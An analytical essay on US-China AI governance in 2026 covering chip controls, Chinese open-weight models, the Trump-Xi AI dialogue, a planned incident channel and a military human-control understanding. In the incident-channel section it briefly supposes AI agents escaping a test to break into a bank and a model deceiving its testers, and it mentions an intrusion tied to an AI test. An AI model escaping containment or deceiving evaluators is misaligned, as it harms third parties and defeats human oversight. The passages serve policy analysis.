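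A rule that took effect on November 19 was meant to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre in Thailand or France therefore has to weigh its Chinese customers against its supply of American chips. If Chinese developers provide a tenth of its revenue and it has no good substitute for Nvidia, it will probably drop those customers. The rule therefore puts political pressure on followers that can work without their governments changing any law.

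Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more per model if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This worst-case forecast came within about a week of the rule taking effect, and the company may find other sources of computing power. If the forecast is roughly right, the control would slow Moonshot considerably but not stop it.

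A control like this enforces a common rule only if the countries it restricts can escape it by following that rule. Under Belfield's agreement, China could regain the right to buy chips by adopting the safety rules and accepting inspections. The November rule depends on who the customer is, so Moonshot can't escape it by testing its models more carefully. For now, American chip controls preserve a lead, which might give American developers time for safety work but gives China no reason to cooperate.

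The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in exchange for verified limits. Belfield thinks this would be less antagonistic than the present policy, though he considers an agreement among American allies more likely than one that includes China. China would also find the offer hard to trust, since a later president could cut off the chips after Chinese developers had come to depend on them.

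Each time the United States uses access to its chips as leverage, it gives other countries a reason to stop depending on them. Suppose losing American chips would cost a country $20 billion in the year it happened, and supporting a domestic industry that could replace them costs $6 billion a year. If the country thinks a cut-off is 10 percent likely in any year, its expected loss is $2 billion, so it keeps buying American chips. If it thinks a cut-off is 50 percent likely, its expected loss is $10 billion, so it builds its own industry. China decided to build its own years ago. A smaller country can't afford to copy the whole supply chain, but it can buy from China once Chinese chips are good enough.

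### Chinese models as an alternative

Models are already much easier to replace than chips. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that when Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July, it drew attention for approaching the leading American systems with comparatively little computing power.

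Open-weight models limit what the United States can demand in return for access to American models, much as the option of listing in Hong Kong limited what it could demand over audits. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once a government has a copy, though the government still needs chips to run it.

Foreign users may value reliable access to a model as much as its quality. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had limited a new model to the United States. Anthropic shut off all access to some of its models because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals. A hospital or ministry abroad might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that the US government cannot cut off.

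The Chinese alternative depends more on the United States than it appears to. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand and of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If he is right, stricter controls on chips and copying could widen the gap between American and Chinese models, and other countries would give up more by refusing American terms.

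Whether China limits its own developers matters even more. If only the United States limits its developers, foreign customers can turn to Chinese models. If both countries apply the same limit, those customers can keep the open-weight models they already have, but they have no obvious supplier of more capable ones. An agreement between the leading AI powers would therefore change other countries' incentives even if none of them signed it.

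### What other countries can do without the leading pair

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

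The list of signatories shows that such countries do not always need Washington's permission, since France and Canada obtained promises from American companies even though the US government did not join. But the terms required little of the companies. Each can decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate, which brings the text close to a sham standard. The promise on alerts is more useful because other signatories can notice when a company has kept a serious incident to itself.

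A large market with a capable regulator can set rules for foreign AI companies without their agreement. If Google or Meta sells an advanced model in the EU, the AI Act already requires the company to report serious incidents, whether or not it signed anything in Paris. Few other middle powers are in this position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 11 of the 20 jurisdictions had a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's could act on its findings. Of the 39 absolute bans the paper examined, 27 did not specify how to detect violations.

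Some middle powers could make a stronger threat. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. In theory, the Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to supply either leading power until both accepted limits. But they rely on American military support, so trying to restrain the United States this way would be enormously risky. Belfield gives alliance politics as one reason they joined the controls on China.

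### Which financial rules the AI rules resemble

Simmons asks whether followers gain by copying a rule and whether the dominant market suffers if they don't. The answers differ for different AI rules.

| AI rule | Follower's incentive to emulate | Harm to the leading AI powers if followers refuse | Closest financial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, documentation and other conditions of sale | Strong for companies that sell in the large market | Small | Accounting rules |
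| Security and reliability standards | Strong where buyers can check them | Large | Bank capital |
| Limits on development | Weak | Large | Money laundering |
| Sharing test results and incident reports | Weak at first | Small, though easy to underestimate | Information sharing between securities regulators |

Conditions of sale will probably spread company by company, and governments may never need to agree on them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that companies tend to push for harmonization when national rules differ too much, so developers may ask for common forms and tests. Information sharing could also go further than the table implies, as it did among securities regulators, because an incident report about a model is useful to every country where the model is used.

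Limits on AI development would tempt some countries to become havens, as money-laundering rules did, but the limits may be harder to evade. A country that hosted forbidden projects would profit more as others grew stricter, just as the Seychelles hoped to. The Seychelles needed only a law and a few willing banks, whereas a haven for frontier AI would need thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and skilled engineers. If the United States, China and the chip-making countries withheld the chips together, they would have more leverage over such a haven than anyone had over an offshore bank. That advantage would last only until better algorithms let developers manage with far fewer chips.

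## What the United States and China have agreed so far

If both governments want common limits on AI, they should sooner or later accept some that the other side can check and that stop them from doing something they would otherwise have done, such as letting a company train a larger model. Governments that expect to gain by defecting will avoid such limits, but they can still hold talks, warn each other about accidents and endorse vague principles, because none of this slows their own developers. Accepting such a limit would therefore be good evidence of shared incentives. If the governments have only held talks, that is much weaker evidence that they have reasons to defect, since governments that want limits also have to begin by talking.

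### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met for the first time in 2026 during Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). He added that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that China was interested in guardrails because of that lead.

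The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesman talked about improving AI governance and did not mention a protocol. Four months later the two countries had signed nothing on guardrails, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

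Officials took up AI again in September, during trade consultations held just before Xi's visit to Washington (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the September talks the countries' first AI dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The current talks could easily drift the same way, because a treasury secretary leads the American side and the talks are attached to a trade negotiation.

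After Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
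| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the dialogue's title does not mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the researchers' sense. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term. The Chinese announcement, however, kept the old one. The difference matters little for a conversation, but a common limit would need to define what it covers.

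The summit produced no major breakthroughs, and the Chinese statement was one page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, which could matter if an AI system caused one.

The leaders also took different positions in public. Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI might threaten humanity, said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

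Trump's explanation is unusually direct evidence of a reason to defect. He gave the relative-gains argument for refusing limits, and a leader who thinks the danger is small has little reason to reject it. He may, however, have been bargaining or addressing American voters. Xi's position is harder to interpret while Chinese developers are behind.

### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He described it as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the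 two countries' differences.

Bessent was mostly describing plans. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarizes the text released by the Treasury, lists the testing exchange and the incident channel among the things the two sides expected to do. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that nothing he described committed either country to slowing AI development.

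Trump and Xi met for the third time on November 19 in Shenzhen, while attending a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The only new agreement in the account is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

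The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. The Chinese foreign ministry recorded him calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", but described no specific safety mechanism. Opposing global rules is consistent with wanting a deal with China, so his speech did not rule out bilateral limits, but it made it hard to see how those limits could later spread through an international body.

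After the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. The official Chinese account mentions no such agreement, and a news aggregator is weak evidence for what would have been the most important result of the year. According to the same report, Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement on rules for it. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the dialogue that already existed.

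The other claim has a much better source. On November 20 Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement.

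Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If an AI system proposes 500 targets and an officer has ten minutes to approve them, a human is involved, but she has only 1.2 seconds for each target. Even if she had more time, the other country could not tell whether she had read the list. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more kinds of military action, so it is more ambitious but harder to check.

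It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may regard the leaders' own conversation as the next exchange. By early December, no results from a separate session of officials appear to have become public.

### What an incident channel can do

The incident channel is the most concrete item in the record. Both governments announced it in nearly the same words, and Bessent has said it is meant to let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, and did not make clear how serious an incident had to be.

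The channel's usefulness could depend on the missing threshold. If a warning is required only after deaths or enormous losses, the break-in at Hugging Face would not have required one. But if every unauthorized login requires a warning, officials will receive so many that they may overlook an important one.

Both countries have a reason to use the channel in some cases, even if they are otherwise racing. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese bank. To use invented numbers, if Washington stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing takes the break-in for an attack and retaliates, doing 50 units of harm to the United States. A warning removes that chance but does 2 units of harm through embarrassment and revealed information. The United States is better off giving the warning, because the expected harm from silence is 5 units.

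- Warn: −2
- Stay silent: 0.10 × (−50) = −5

The United States therefore warns China when China could mistake an accident for an attack. If a model instead deceives its testers inside an American laboratory and never reaches a foreign network, China cannot mistake this for an attack, so the United States loses nothing by staying silent and still loses 2 by warning. Yet Chinese developers might badly need to know, because their own models could behave the same way. The channel is therefore likely to carry warnings about accidents that the other country would notice anyway, and much less likely to carry findings that would help both countries judge how dangerous the technology is.

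Securities regulators agreed to share evidence of fraud even when Simmons's theory implies they had little incentive to, and their agreements multiplied. This is an encouraging precedent for the incident channel, because both arrangements rest on informal promises that give each side something it needs. But a securities regulator normally asks for particular records and so knows when a foreign counterpart has refused, while a government waiting for a warning about AI may never learn that there was anything to report. Sharing was also less risky for securities regulators, because trading records reveal little about a country's military strength.

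A securities regulator also knows which foreign agency to call, and that agency often has the power to obtain the records. AI has no obvious equivalent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who know most about testing advanced models often have no regulatory or political power, and the officials with power lack the capacity to evaluate the models. If the Treasury is the point of contact, it will need someone else to explain what a model did.

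A government also can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. California's and New York's laws give developers days to report most serious incidents, and the reports go to state authorities. OpenAI needed days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own test, so even with a hotline, a prompt warning to Beijing would have required better monitoring inside the company.

Some specialists doubt that the two governments would use a hotline in a crisis. A commentary published by China-US Focus after the earlier AI talks called an incidents hotline "of questionable value" because previous crisis channels between the countries had worked poorly. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

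Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful. They point to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, and conclude that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. The AI dialogue does reasonably well on value but worse on scope, because "risks and benefits" could include almost anything, from pathogens to chip exports. It is still unknown whether its meetings will be regular.

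### The United Nations call

On November 23, four days after Trump's speech in Shenzhen, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal went well beyond anything Trump and Xi had announced, since independent overseers could in principle check whether a country was keeping its promises.

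Drezner would expect little from a UN framework, because the American president had just rejected global regulation. China looks like a more natural supporter, as Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards in July. But China risks little by supporting a UN framework as long as it expects the United States to block it. China's attitude to independent inspectors in its data centres would be better evidence of whether its support is serious. China also did not join the Paris Call, which was much weaker.

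Drezner's four outcomes describe standards, but much of the 2026 record is talks about standards that do not exist yet, so the table gives the closest match for each item.

| Item | Position in early December 2026 | Closest outcome in Drezner's terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments have announced it | None, because it contains no rule |
| Incident channel | Both have agreed to set it up, without publishing thresholds or duties | A harmonized rule, if they fill in the details and use it |
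| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects it | A harmonized rule, if both countries adopt the same tests |
| Protocol against misuse by non-state groups | Bessent announced it in May, and the countries had signed nothing by mid-September | A club standard, if the two countries impose it on others |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent has described it, and neither side has explained how it will work | A sham standard, unless more detail follows |
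| Global framework under the UN | Guterres has asked for it, and Trump opposes global regulation | A sham standard or rival standards |

The military understanding gets the harshest label because it already serves the political purpose that Drezner attributes to sham standards. Bessent could present it as an achievement although it had not visibly changed what either army does. Strictly speaking, it is less than a sham standard, because governments formally adopt sham standards and have not formally adopted this understanding.

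Nothing in the table limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may develop one. The items closest to harmonized rules are warnings and testing methods, which both governments might want even if each intended to outpace the other in AI.

### How much can seven months of talks show?

The record so far fits the prediction based on reasons to defect, but it is only weak evidence for it. Suppose an observer began 2026 thinking it equally likely that the governments had shared incentives or reasons to defect. Because negotiations are slow, she thought there was an 85 percent chance that governments with shared incentives would have produced only talks by December. For governments with reasons to defect, she put the chance at 95 percent. Seeing only talks by December would then raise her probability that the governments had reasons to defect from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

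- Probability of reasons to defect, after seeing only talks = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) = 53 percent
- Probability of shared incentives, if she had seen a costly limit = 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05) = 75 percent

Talks alone should barely change her mind. If three years pass without a limit, and she thinks only 40 percent of governments with shared incentives would take that long, the probability that the governments have reasons to defect rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70 percent.

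A communication channel between rival powers can soon be followed by limits that require sacrifice, or it can exist for decades without them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests less than two months later, and accepted limits on long-range missiles in 1972. American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea, with interruptions, under a 1998 agreement, but those talks have not led to limits on either navy.

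Lack of time is only a partial excuse. At the September summit China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two governments worked on tariff cuts covering roughly $30 billion of goods in each direction. They can evidently agree on amounts and dates within months when they want to. But limits on AI would be harder to check than coal imports, which can be weighed, because nobody has yet built a trusted way to measure what happens inside a rival's data centre.

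The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The timing is some evidence that Washington did not want the dialogue to interfere with preserving its lead. It is not evidence that Washington would refuse a verified limit in exchange for relaxing the controls, because neither government is known to have offered this trade.

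Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they publish a threshold for incident alerts, the channel will become more useful, but this would be little help in deciding between the two explanations, since both already predict warnings. An agreement to let each other's inspectors into even one large data centre would be far more informative, because a government that planned to defect would have good reason to refuse.
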